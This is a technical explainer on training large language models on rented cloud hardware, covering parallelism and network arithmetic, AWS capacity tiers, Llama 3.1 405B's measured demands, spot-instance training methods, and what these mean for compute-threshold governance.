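# Large AI training runs on rented cloud hardware, and what they mean for compute governance

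## What a training run needs and what a cloud sells

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the long calculation that sets their values. Developers run this calculation on accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), and the largest models take many thousands of accelerators working together for months. Few organisations own that much hardware, and many others rent it from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells time on the machines inside them. Whether rented machines can handle a large training run is partly a question of engineering and cost, but it also matters to governments because much of the policy for overseeing AI development is based on the assumption that large runs happen in big, conspicuous, purpose-built facilities.

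The same cloud providers rent out two kinds of product. With commodity cloud, a customer hires standard machines by the hour and gets ordinary data-centre networking, with no guarantee that any two machines are near each other. With a contracted cluster, a company negotiates for, say, ten thousand accelerators on one fast network and keeps them for a year or more. Both are "the cloud", so people who disagree about whether the cloud can train a frontier model may each be right about a different product.

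### One training step

Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a run processes them in batches, often of several million tokens. The accelerators repeat the same steps for each batch. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts each next token. A formula then scores how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Together, these values form the gradient. If many chips split the batch, each has a gradient only for its own share, so the chips exchange and sum their gradients. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the sum to adjust every parameter, and the next batch begins.

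Workers usually exchange gradients through an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients of all workers and gives each worker the result. In the common "ring" version, workers pass pieces of the gradient to their neighbours until everyone holds the total. Each worker sends nearly twice the size of the gradient, however many workers there are. Training is tightly coupled because no worker can start the next step without the total, so one slow link or chip delays all the workers.

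The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes slopes both for the parameters and for the values that flow between layers. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is in FLOP, single operations on numbers with a fractional part. The formula slightly underestimates the compute needed for very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. Chips never reach their advertised speed in practice. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization, and around 40% is decent for a large, well-run job.

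### Dividing the work among chips

A made-up but realistic model shows where the data goes. It has 30 billion parameters in 48 layers and passes 7,168 numbers per token from each layer to the next. It trains in batches of 4 million tokens on 1,024 Nvidia H100s, in 128 servers of eight. One batch takes 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, the arithmetic for a batch takes about 1.8 seconds.

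No single chip can hold this model. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter (two each for the parameter and its gradient, and twelve for the optimizer's records), or 480 gigabytes for this model, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore divide the work across chips in three main ways.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips, which then have to combine their partial results inside every layer, typically twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If the eight chips of one server split the model this way, each sends about 150 gigabytes per step over 192 separate exchanges, and the calculation stalls until each exchange finishes. Tensor parallelism sends by far the most data of the three methods, and engineers normally keep it inside a server, where the links are fastest.

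Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or server a group of whole layers, as on an assembly line. Data crosses only at the boundaries between groups. In this example, one server handles 31,250 tokens per step, so under half a gigabyte crosses each boundary in each direction. The drawback is that some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties.

In data parallelism, each server (or group of servers) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the servers combine their gradients in an all-reduce. The gradient here is 60 gigabytes, and each server sends about twice that, 120 gigabytes, or 15 for each of its eight chips. That is a tenth of the tensor-parallel traffic, but it has to cross the network between servers.

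Units cause real trouble at this point. Network speeds normally come in gigabits per second (Gbps), while memory sizes and the links inside a server come in gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gbps connection moves 50 gigabytes a second. On a 3,200 Gbps connection, a server sends its 120 gigabytes in 0.3 seconds, and software can hide much of that behind the backward pass. On 100 Gbps the transfer takes 9.6 seconds, and the chips sit idle more than 80% of the time even if calculation and communication overlap perfectly. On 10 Gbps it takes 96 seconds, all for less than two seconds of arithmetic. These are best cases, with no allowance for congestion or delay. (Meta's published account of training Llama 3.1 405B gives measured demands for a real and much larger run.)

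Distance slows communication even where bandwidth is plentiful. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil pointed to the fixed delay at each connection along the way and to the speed of light in fibre, which is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Larger batches reduce communication by spreading each exchange over more arithmetic, though beyond some size they stop improving the model much per token. Low-communication training reduces it further by letting groups of accelerators work alone for many steps between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the reduction in synchronisation between data-parallel copies at as much as a factor of 500, but leaves open whether tensor and pipeline parallelism allow anything similar.

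A run that lasts weeks will lose chips to faults, and in tightly coupled training one failure stops the whole job. Operators therefore periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and optimizer state from which the run can resume. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for the 30-billion-parameter example would take up roughly 420 gigabytes. Saving more often takes more time and storage traffic but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. This trade-off matters a good deal on machines that a provider may take back at short notice.

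### Three tiers of rentable capacity

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud providers, rents out machines, which it calls instances, through its EC2 service. Most of the speeds below come from its published specifications, *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*. The per-accelerator figures are each instance's total divided by its number of accelerators.

| Tier | Example | Accelerators | Network per server | Per accelerator | Purchase and size limit |
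|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General machines | M8i-flex | none | up to 12.5 to up to 30 Gbps | none | hourly, within an account quota |
| General machines | G6, largest size | 8 L4 | 100 Gbps | 12.5 Gbps | hourly, within an account quota |
| Servers on a fast fabric | P5 | 8 H100 | 3,200 Gbps | 400 Gbps | hourly within a quota, or reservations of up to 256 servers |
| Servers on a fast fabric | P6-B300 | 8 Blackwell Ultra | 6,400 Gbps | 800 Gbps | as for P5 |
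| Servers on a fast fabric | P6e-GB200 UltraServer | 72 Blackwell | 28,800 Gbps | 400 Gbps | reservation, one UltraServer per block |
| Contracted cluster | P5 servers in an UltraCluster | 8 H100 per server | 3,200 Gbps | 400 Gbps | negotiated, up to 20,000 GPUs |

The network speeds listed for general machines overstate what a long training run can use. AWS puts "up to" in front of every M8i-flex figure. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*, smaller machines have a lower baseline speed and can exceed it only in bursts, typically for 5 to 60 minutes, and only if the shared network has room. One older small machine listed at "up to 10" Gbps has a baseline of 0.75 Gbps. A training run sends data heavily at every step for days or weeks, so the baseline is the number to plan around. AWS also caps any single stream of data between two machines at 5 Gbps by default, or 10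 Gbps if the customer asks for them to be placed close together in a cluster placement group. Software can open several streams at once or use a faster AWS protocol, but even then the speeds are far below those of the next tier.

A fast network does not by itself indicate AI hardware. AWS's *Now generally available* (2025) announced the M8gn, a general-purpose machine with up to 600 Gbps of network bandwidth and no accelerators, for jobs such as large file systems and caches. Machines that combine accelerators with a fast network are not necessarily meant for training either. The largest G7e server, which AWS aims mainly at running finished models, has eight accelerators and 1,600 Gbps, or 200 Gbps per accelerator.

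Hourly hire comes with quotas, which AWS counts in virtual processors (vCPUs). AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a new account's default quota as 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the G and P families, which have GPUs. Customers can request more in each region. An eight-GPU P6-B200 server counts as 192 vCPUs, so 256 of them would need a quota of 49,152. The claim that anyone can hire GPU machines by the hour is therefore true of one or two machines, after a short exchange with the provider, but doubtful for hundreds.

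A second network sets the middle tier apart. *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (AWS, 2026) lists 300 Gbps of ordinary networking for each server alongside 6.4 terabits a second (6,400 Gbps) on AWS's fast fabric. The fabric lets an accelerator in one server read and write the memory of an accelerator in another without going through the host processor. Links inside the server are faster still, at 900 gigabytes a second per chip for the H100 and 1,800 for the Blackwell generation. Those figures add both directions together, while the network figures apply to each direction separately. Counted the same way, an H100 has about nine times as much bandwidth to its neighbours in the server as to the outside. *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, also from AWS, gives the fabric bandwidth per GPU as "400 GB ps", but AWS's own totals work out only if the figure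 is 400 giga*bits*.

Customers can reserve these servers without negotiating. Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one block can hold up to 64 servers, and an organisation can hold up to 256 on any date across all its accounts, which is 2,048 accelerators at eight per server. AWS places a block's servers close together on the fast fabric, and they do not count against the hourly quota. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a block lasts from one to 182 days, and customers can book one up to eight weeks ahead. The price depends on supply and demand when AWS makes the offer, and stays fixed afterwards. Customers cannot cancel, and the largest blocks are not available for every server type in every region.

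A contracted cluster uses much the same servers and links as self-service rentals, but the customer pays to have many servers close together for a long period. AWS groups P5 servers into what it calls UltraClusters, with up to 20,000 H100 or H200 GPUs on one network, and says the P6 generation scales to tens of thousands. Self-service limits don't apply at this scale. The buyer and provider negotiate the size, price and term, and they seldom publish the details.

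### Why governments look at chips

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI development through the hardware it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which others can easily pass on once a copy is out, whereas chips are physical objects. Their owner can shut other people out, two users cannot both have a chip's full capacity at once, and an inspector can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms supply them. When the paper was written, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Large installations are also hard to hide, since they draw tens of megawatts, fill buildings the size of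 several football fields and need permits and power connections.

The claim that frontier training is hard to hide assumes that it needs a great many chips on fast links in a large facility. The arithmetic of the all-reduce is a major reason to believe this. But Sastry and colleagues noted that training spread across many data centres could weaken detection, and that an outsider who finds a data centre learns little about what runs there unless the operator reports it. Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models that laboratories have already trained across several sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of Sastry's co-authors, told Transformer that fears about distributed training are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Their argument seems right for frontier runs but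 is less reassuring about somewhat smaller ones. A customer may be able to rent enough hardware for those, and some legal duties begin at that scale.

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds for training compute in FLOP, regardless of who owns the chips. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its provider, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP in its definition of a frontier model. Under the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 400 billion parameters reaches the California threshold after about 42 trillion.

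AWS's self-service maximum of 2,048 H100s, running for 182 days at 400 trillion useful operations a second each, would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly over the European line. A contracted cluster of 20,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 in the same time, slightly over the Californian line. The self-service run would be difficult because AWS would need to have enough servers free for half a year, and it recommends these reservations for jobs of days or weeks. The run would also take four blocks, and AWS promises to place machines close together only within a block. Newer chips make such a run easier, however. AWS rates its B200 servers at up to twice the performance of its H200 servers.

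Such a run would draw about 2.6 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for each of its 256 eight-chip H100 systems. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts. Nobody will be able to pick out a 2.6-megawatt run in a satellite image of a data centre full of other customers' machines, but the provider knows about it from the start because it takes the booking and bills the customer.

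## Llama 3.1 405B: the network and storage demands of a large run

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. The run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. It is no longer recent, but it is still the best-documented run of its size. Meta's Llama Team published the size of the cluster, how the model was split across GPUs, the speed of the storage and a count of failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

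Meta owned the cluster, so the run doesn't prove that training on this scale can be done on rented machines, but its measured demands can be compared with what the three tiers of rentable hardware provide. Larger runs have since had greater demands. Meta's clusters grew from 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 in under two years. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network used for Llama 3.1's successor, Llama 4. That network can connect more than 100,000 GPUs across several neighbouring buildings.

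### The cluster and the division of the model

The run used up to 16,384 H100s, in servers of eight, from a cluster of about 24,000. Inside each server, the GPUs communicated over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection. Each GPU also had a 400 Gbps connection to the network outside its server, or 3,200 Gbps per server. Racks of two servers formed pods of 3,072 GPUs, within which all the GPUs could send data at full speed at once. The links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for full-speed traffic, which network engineers call 1:7 oversubscription. If all the GPUs in a pod sent data out of it at once, each would get about 57 Gbps. Meta's scheduling software therefore placed the work so that little traffic crossed between pods. Si and colleagues report that Meta reduced the ratio to 1:2.8 for Llama 4.

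The network ran on Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres, with a protocol called RoCE, which gives the same direct access to remote memory as AWS's fast fabric. Meta (2026) has since released a successor, MetaRoCE, for what it calls commodity Ethernet, meaning standard networking equipment, though a network built from this equipment can still be used only for AI. According to Meta (2024), each of its training racks is on two separate networks. The front-end network carries training text, checkpoints and logs, and the back-end network carries only traffic between GPUs.

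Meta also had to change how the back-end network chose paths. Ordinary data-centre traffic consists of many small, independent flows, which switches can spread roughly at random over the available paths. Training produces a few very large flows that start within milliseconds of each other, and any one of them can fill a link. Random placement often puts two of these on the same path while another path is empty. Meta first tried fixed paths, but when a job filled only part of a rack, congestion cut training performance by 30% or slightly more in the worst cases. It later split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 flows and reconfigured the switches to spread them, which improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%. A customer on a shared cloud network can split the traffic in software but can't reconfigure the switches.

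For most of the run, Meta split the work across GPUs in three ways. Tensor parallelism split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server, and pipeline parallelism spread the 126 layers over 16 servers. One copy of the model took up 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs. The cluster held 128 copies, each processing its own share of the batch. For a late stage of training on very long texts, Meta added a fourth method that split each text across GPUs. Utilization was between 38% and 43% throughout.

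### Exchanging gradients between servers

For most of the run, a batch held 16 million tokens. The arithmetic for one batch was:

6 × 405 × 10^9 parameters × 16 × 10^6 tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

Each GPU sustained about 400 teraFLOP/s (400 trillion operations a second), so 16,384 of them needed about six seconds per batch. *Checkmate* (2025), a proposal for lower-overhead checkpointing, assumes 4.58 seconds for a similar workload. At Meta's batch size, a 4.58-second batch would require nearly 520 teraFLOP/s per GPU, so six seconds fits the published figures better.

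At two bytes per parameter, the full gradient is 810 gigabytes. Each of the 128 GPUs that share a copy of the model holds 6.3 gigabytes of it, and must combine its piece with the matching pieces in the 127 other copies. In this operation, called an all-reduce, each GPU sends nearly twice the size of its piece, or about 12.7 gigabytes. That takes 0.25 seconds at 400 Gbps per GPU, or about eight seconds if eight GPUs share one 100 Gbps connection.

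Meta's real traffic was heavier, because its GPUs summed gradients at four bytes per number to keep training numerically stable. Meta also had each GPU store only part of the optimizer state, so the GPUs had to collect updated parameters from one another. If parameters took two bytes each and the GPUs exchanged gradients and parameters once per step, each GPU sent about 19 gigabytes per step.

| Network | Data sent per GPU | Transfer time | Step without overlap | Step with perfect overlap |
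|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps per GPU | 12.7 GB | 0.25 s | 6.2 s | 5.9 s |
| 400 Gbps per GPU | 19 GB | 0.4 s | 6.3 s | 5.9 s |
| 100 Gbps shared by eight GPUs | 12.7 GB | 8.1 s | 14 s | 8.1 s |
| 100 Gbps shared by eight GPUs | 19 GB | 12 s | 18 s | 12 s |

Overlap means a GPU communicates while it calculates. Once the backward pass finishes a layer, that layer's gradient can be sent while the GPU works on the preceding layer. The same amount of data still has to move, but the step takes only as long as the slower of the two activities, rather than their sum. In practice the overlap is never perfect. Meta's GPUs, for example, added up gradients over several small portions of the batch, and a layer's total is final only after the last portion. Si and colleagues nevertheless find that data-parallel transfers often overlap well with calculation in large runs.

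Overlapping communication with computation saves a few percent on the fast network. On the slow network, perfect overlap would roughly halve the loss. The GPUs would still sit idle for 27% to 51% of the time, because eight to twelve seconds of traffic cannot fit within six seconds of computation.

This failure depends on how many GPUs share the batch. If the same model were trained on 2,048 H100s, with 16 copies instead of 128 and the same batch size, each GPU would have eight times as much arithmetic per step, taking about 47 seconds, but slightly less gradient traffic. Even at 100 Gbps per server, the transfer would take 8 to 11 seconds and could largely overlap with the calculation. However, the run would take much longer. Meta's 16,384 GPUs needed about 67 days of uninterrupted arithmetic at this rate, and 2,048 would need about 18 months. As long as the traffic inside each layer stays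 within a server, a slow network between servers therefore limits how fast a developer can finish a run of this kind more than whether the developer can do it at all.

### Why tensor-parallel traffic stays inside a server

Each copy of the model processed 131,072 tokens per step, in 16 sequences of 8,192. Between layers, each token is represented by 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, which comes to 4.3 gigabytes for all the tokens. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across eight GPUs, and each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount in every all-reduce. With four all-reduces per layer and about eight layers per server, each GPU sends roughly 237 gigabytes per step, nearly 19 times the two-byte gradient traffic.

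NVLink on an H100 carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, so this communication takes about half a second. It would take 4.7 seconds over the 400 Gbps network, and about two and a half minutes over a 100 Gbps connection shared by eight GPUs. Little of it can overlap with computation, and Si and colleagues describe tensor-parallel communication as often "fully exposed". Even on Meta's fast network, moving it out of the server would have nearly doubled the length of a step.

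Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, adds waiting time that more bandwidth cannot remove. If a server handles its 16 sequences one at a time, its GPUs perform about 500 all-reduces per step. Each all-reduce takes 14 successive transfers in a simple ring of eight GPUs, for a total of about 7,000. A delay of 20 microseconds per transfer adds up to 0.14 seconds of waiting, while a delay of one millisecond adds up to seven seconds, longer than the arithmetic for the whole step. Latency also grows quickly with distance. In the Llama 4 network, latency between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is seven times the latency within a rack. It is 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings.

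Pipeline traffic is much lighter. A server in the middle of the pipeline sends about 8.6 gigabytes per step, including both results sent forward and gradients sent back, which takes 0.7 seconds even at 100 Gbps. Meta gave each server several separate groups of layers to reduce idle time, which increases the traffic somewhat. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism innermost and put data parallelism, which tolerates delay best, on the longest routes.

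### Reading text and saving checkpoints

Meta's storage system for the run, Tectonic, offered 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers. It could sustain 2 terabytes a second and peak at 7. Reading the training text required almost none of that speed. A token of English averages 3.94 characters with Llama 3's tokenizer, so 16 million tokens every six seconds come to about 11 megabytes a second for the entire cluster, which a good home internet connection could handle.

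Inefficient access patterns can slow a run even when its average storage demand is low. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the Korean infrastructure company Lablup analysed the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, with SK Telecom handling cloud operations. Tests on two to four servers went well, but on 60 servers loading the data took more than eight hours because the machines were making huge numbers of small, scattered reads at the same time. Reorganising the files and adjusting the storage system cut this to under eight minutes.

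Checkpoints require the fastest storage. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, puts a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model at 5.29 terabytes. All the GPUs write at once, then stop until the next save, and Meta's team found that these bursts could briefly saturate even Tectonic. A full save takes 2.6 seconds at 2 terabytes a second. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports saving the 405B model in under ten seconds on a US government supercomputer, at nearly 1 terabyte a second. A save over a single 100 Gbps connection to storage would take seven minutes.

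How much a slow save matters depends on how often the run has to fall back on a checkpoint.

### Failures and the best checkpoint interval

The Llama run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions for maintenance or changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected, roughly one every three hours. The team attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults were the largest group. Their published counts add up to 268, or 64% of the unexpected interruptions, although the text of the report gives 58.7%. Automation handled nearly all of the restarts, so staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

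The time between failures shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of machines, but failures per server vary a good deal. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters of similar design. One had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other 2.3. By the same measure, the Llama run had 3.8 and the Solar Open run about 7, counting every abnormal end to a training session. Kokolis and colleagues use the less reliable cluster's rate to project a failure every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes at 131,072. They also give 7.9 hours for jobs of 1,024 GPUs, although the same rate would imply about 29 hours.

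If training pauses during each save, failures and checkpoints together cost a run approximately this share of its time:

share lost ≈ S/T + T/(2M) + R/M

S is the time to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints, M the average time between failures and R the time to restart. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The third does not depend on T, so the best interval balances only the first two:

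best T = √(2 × S × M)

This is the Young/Daly rule, which long predates large language models. The table applies it to the 5.29-terabyte checkpoint and Meta's average of 3.1 hours between unexpected failures.

| Storage write speed | Example | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost, before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 TB/s | Tectonic's peak | 0.8 s | 2 min | 1% |
| 2 TB/s | Tectonic, sustained | 2.6 s | 4 min | 2% |
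| 500 GB/s | Lustre storage at ALCF | 11 s | 8 min | 4% |
| 40 GB/s | average save on the Solar Open cluster | 2.2 min | 29 min | 15% |
| 12.5 GB/s | one 100 Gbps connection | 7 min | 51 min | 28% |

The same 40 gigabytes a second was adequate for Solar Open, because its checkpoints were about a quarter of the size and the run failed only once every 56 hours. During the main phase its operators saved every 134 minutes, three times the best interval of 45, and lost 2.2% of their time, compared with about 1.3% under the rule. An interval somewhat off the optimum wastes little time when failures are rare. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, whose developers chose 48 minutes.

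Slow storage is also less of an obstacle if the GPUs don't have to wait for it. With asynchronous checkpointing, each server copies its state into its own main memory, then training resumes while the data goes to permanent storage in the background. VAST Data, a storage vendor, describes an 800-billion-parameter run that saved every 40 minutes, with each transfer typically taking 3.6 minutes. If the Llama run saved this way every ten minutes over a single 100 Gbps connection, it would lose about 12 minutes of work per failure: five because failures come halfway through the interval on average, and seven because the newest checkpoint may still be incomplete. The run would lose between 6% and 7% of its time, plus brief pauses for copying, instead of 28%.

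Restarts are harder to speed up. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, which leaves at most 130 hours for 466 interruptions, or an average of under 17 minutes each, including repeated work. On the Solar Open cluster, reloading alone took 33 minutes on average, which would have taken up 18% of the time at the Llama run's failure rate. *FFTrainer* (2025), a design for faster recovery, cites 1,000 seconds just to re-establish communication among 2,048 GPUs. The operator also needs spare machines, because tightly coupled training cannot restart with a server missing. Solar Open had three spares for 60 working servers. When some replaced hardware came back without valid software licences, automatic restarts failed for hours because the cluster lacked a sixtieth usable server.

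These problems are more severe in later runs. At the Llama run's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes, which is less time than Solar Open needed to reload. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a way to keep training through failures on clusters of that size, says the usual rule for how often to save checkpoints no longer holds when restarts cause most of the lost time. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb of 20 checkpoints between failures, with less than 5% of the time spent saving. By that rule, 16,000 accelerators need a save every 9.3 minutes that takes no more than 28 seconds, and 100,000 need one every 1.5 minutes that takes no more than 4.4 seconds. (MLCommons calls this growth exponential, but its figures rise in proportion to the number of accelerators.) For a trillion-parameter model with a 15-terabyte checkpoint, the larger cluster would need storage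 that writes 3.4 terabytes a second. Meta's work for Llama 4 included a version of all-reduce that tolerates failures and software that started a job on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster.

### Which tier could have carried the run

| Demand | General machines, eight GPUs on 100 Gbps | Self-service servers on a fast fabric | Contracted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100-class GPUs at once | no | no, AWS stops at 2,048 | yes, AWS offers up to 20,000 |
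| Gradient exchange within a six-second step | no, 8 to 12 s | yes, 0.25 to 0.4 s | yes, if the links between groups of servers hold up |
| Tensor-parallel traffic | only with NVLink or similar in each server | yes, about 0.5 s | yes, about 0.5 s |
| Pipeline traffic | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading text | yes | yes | yes |
| Saving checkpoints | depends on the storage | depends on the storage | depends on the storage |

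The storage requirement is the same in every column because the servers' connections are not the limit. Split across 2,048 servers, the checkpoint is 2.6 gigabytes per server, which even a 100 Gbps connection can send in a fifth of a second. The customer needs a storage system that can accept data from all the servers at once, at hundreds of gigabytes a second for simple saves or rather less for asynchronous ones. A customer on general machines would also have to send checkpoints over the same network as the gradients. Meta avoided this by using two networks.

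Only the contracted cluster meets every demand, and even there the advertised speed per server is not enough to confirm it. Meta's experience with oversubscribed links and colliding flows suggests that a buyer should also ask how much bandwidth remains between distant parts of the cluster. Among the self-service servers, an AWS P5 matches one of Meta's servers in both GPUs and network bandwidth, but too few are on offer for a run of this size.

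## Training on ordinary and interruptible cloud machines

The arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that a run can tolerate a slow network between servers if fewer chips share a large batch and tensor-parallel traffic stays off that network. Between 2021 and 2023, several teams tried this on rented machines. Most used spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that a provider rents out cheaply. These machines are scattered, and the provider may take them back at short notice, even in the middle of a run.

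### Pipelines over 10 Gbps Ethernet

In *Varuna*, Athlur, Saran and colleagues (2021) trained language models on up to 300 Nvidia V100s, rented as spot machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each machine had one GPU and 10 Gbps Ethernet. All were in one region, but traffic between any two could pass through several congested switches. The main baseline was Nvidia's Megatron software with tensor parallelism, which the team ran on the same cheap machines and on a "hypercluster" of 16 servers, each with 16 V100s on NVLink and a 200 Gbps network between servers.

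For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, tensor parallelism makes each GPU send 2.4 gigabytes per training example of 1,024 tokens. Pipeline parallelism needs 7.5 megabytes, about 300 times less. At 10 Gbps, the transfer takes 1.9 seconds with tensor parallelism and six milliseconds with pipeline parallelism. A pipeline stage also doesn't have to stop for each exchange, because it can work on another micro-batch (a small portion of the batch) while earlier results are in transit. If a gradient arrives late, Varuna runs other work that is ready.

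On an 8.3-billion-parameter model, Varuna processed 0.56 examples a second per GPU on the spot machines. That was 18 times Megatron's speed on the same machines and 17% above Megatron's speed on the hypercluster. Both comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. When Athlur and colleagues switched Megatron to pipeline parallelism on single-GPU machines, Varuna's lead shrank to 13%. Varuna itself ran about 21% slower on the spot machines than on the hypercluster, and the slowdown was similar for models of 2.5 billion and 20 billion parameters. But spot machines cost a quarter to a fifth as much as dedicated ones, so they still provided far more training per dollar, at least before counting interruptions.

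Copies of the model still have to exchange gradients, but in a pipeline each GPU holds only part of the gradient. With seven copies of the 2.5-billion-parameter model, each split into nine stages, each GPU sends just under a gigabyte per batch at two bytes per value. That takes 0.8 seconds at 10 Gbps, while the whole batch took 70 seconds. The batch had 8,192 examples, 16 times as many as in Megatron's published run. To check that the larger batch did no harm, Athlur and colleagues trained the model to the end, and it matched Megatron's published score for predicting unseen text.

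### Why wider layers need less communication

*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) gives a general argument for running pipelines over slow links, called the square-cube law after the principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. A layer's width is how many numbers it passes on for each token. Traffic between pipeline stages grows in proportion to the width, but the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, because the number of entries in the layer's weight matrices does. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic and quadruples the arithmetic, so the network has twice as long to carry each byte.

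In a standard language-model layer, training takes about 72*d*² operations per token, and a stage boundary carries 2*d* bytes in each direction at two bytes per number. The link speed that a stage needs is therefore roughly:

bytes per second each way ≈ useful operations per second / (36 × *d* × layers per GPU)

Athlur and colleagues also trained a 200-billion-parameter model with layers 12,960 wide, placing about one layer on each GPU. At 25 trillion useful operations a second, close to what each of their GPUs achieved, a GPU holding one such layer needs about 0.4 Gbps of bandwidth. This is consistent with *SWARM Parallelism*, which reports that some larger models can train at full efficiency on hundreds of megabits a second. An H100 doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7 Gbps for the same layer, so faster chips offset much of the bandwidth saved by wider layers.

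The law doesn't help with gradients, because their size grows with *d*², as the arithmetic does. It applies to tensor parallelism in theory, but according to *SWARM Parallelism*, splitting each layer across machines linked at 500 Mbps becomes practical only above a width of about 65,000, four times the width of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Sharding to suit public-cloud networks

Pipelines require engineers to cut a model into balanced stages. Many developers prefer sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. GPUs collect each layer's parameters from one another just before using them. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software spread the slices over the whole cluster. That works well if the network between servers is nearly as fast as the links inside them, but on AWS's V100 servers the internal links were about 24 times faster than the 100 Gbps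 network.

*MiCS* (Zhang, Chiu and colleagues, 2022), a project with several Amazon researchers, divided the GPUs into groups just large enough to hold one full copy of the model. A 10-billion-parameter model needs about 160 gigabytes of memory and fits in one eight-GPU server, so its parameters never cross the network between servers. Data moved at about 128 gigabytes a second within a server, compared with 11 across eight servers. The GPUs add up their gradients within each group after every micro-batch, but across groups only once per batch.

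This gave up to 2.8 times DeepSpeed's throughput in the main tests, which used 100 Gbps networking, and up to 2.2 times on newer A100 servers with 400 Gbps. Zhang and colleagues also trained a proprietary 100-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s and reported reaching 54.5% of the GPUs' peak speed. That figure includes a forward pass that the GPUs repeat to save memory. Excluding the repeated pass, it is about 41%, which is within the range Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

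However, these machines had AWS's fast network and were not spot machines, so the result applies to the middle tier of rentable hardware. The 100-billion-parameter run used 64 servers, the number AWS now lets a customer reserve in one block.

### Keeping a job alive when machines vanish

Varuna handles a lost machine by dividing the job up again, which Athlur and colleagues call job morphing. Every GPU sends regular signals to a manager program. If some stop, or new machines become available, the program simulates the possible combinations of pipeline depth and number of copies, then picks the fastest. Each simulation takes under a second, and the predicted times were within about 5% of measured times.

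The best number of pipeline stages depends on how many GPUs are left. With 36 GPUs, six copies of a six-stage pipeline worked best. With 100, eleven copies of a nine-stage pipeline beat sixteen copies of a six-stage one by 6%, because each GPU in a deeper pipeline has less gradient data to exchange. When GPUs disappear, the others process more micro-batches before each optimizer step, so the batch size stays the same. Varuna saves each layer separately, so it can load an old checkpoint even after the stage boundaries have moved.

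Over 60 hours, total throughput on the 2.5-billion-parameter model ranged from 50 to 250 examples a second as the number of available machines changed, while throughput per GPU varied by only 15%.

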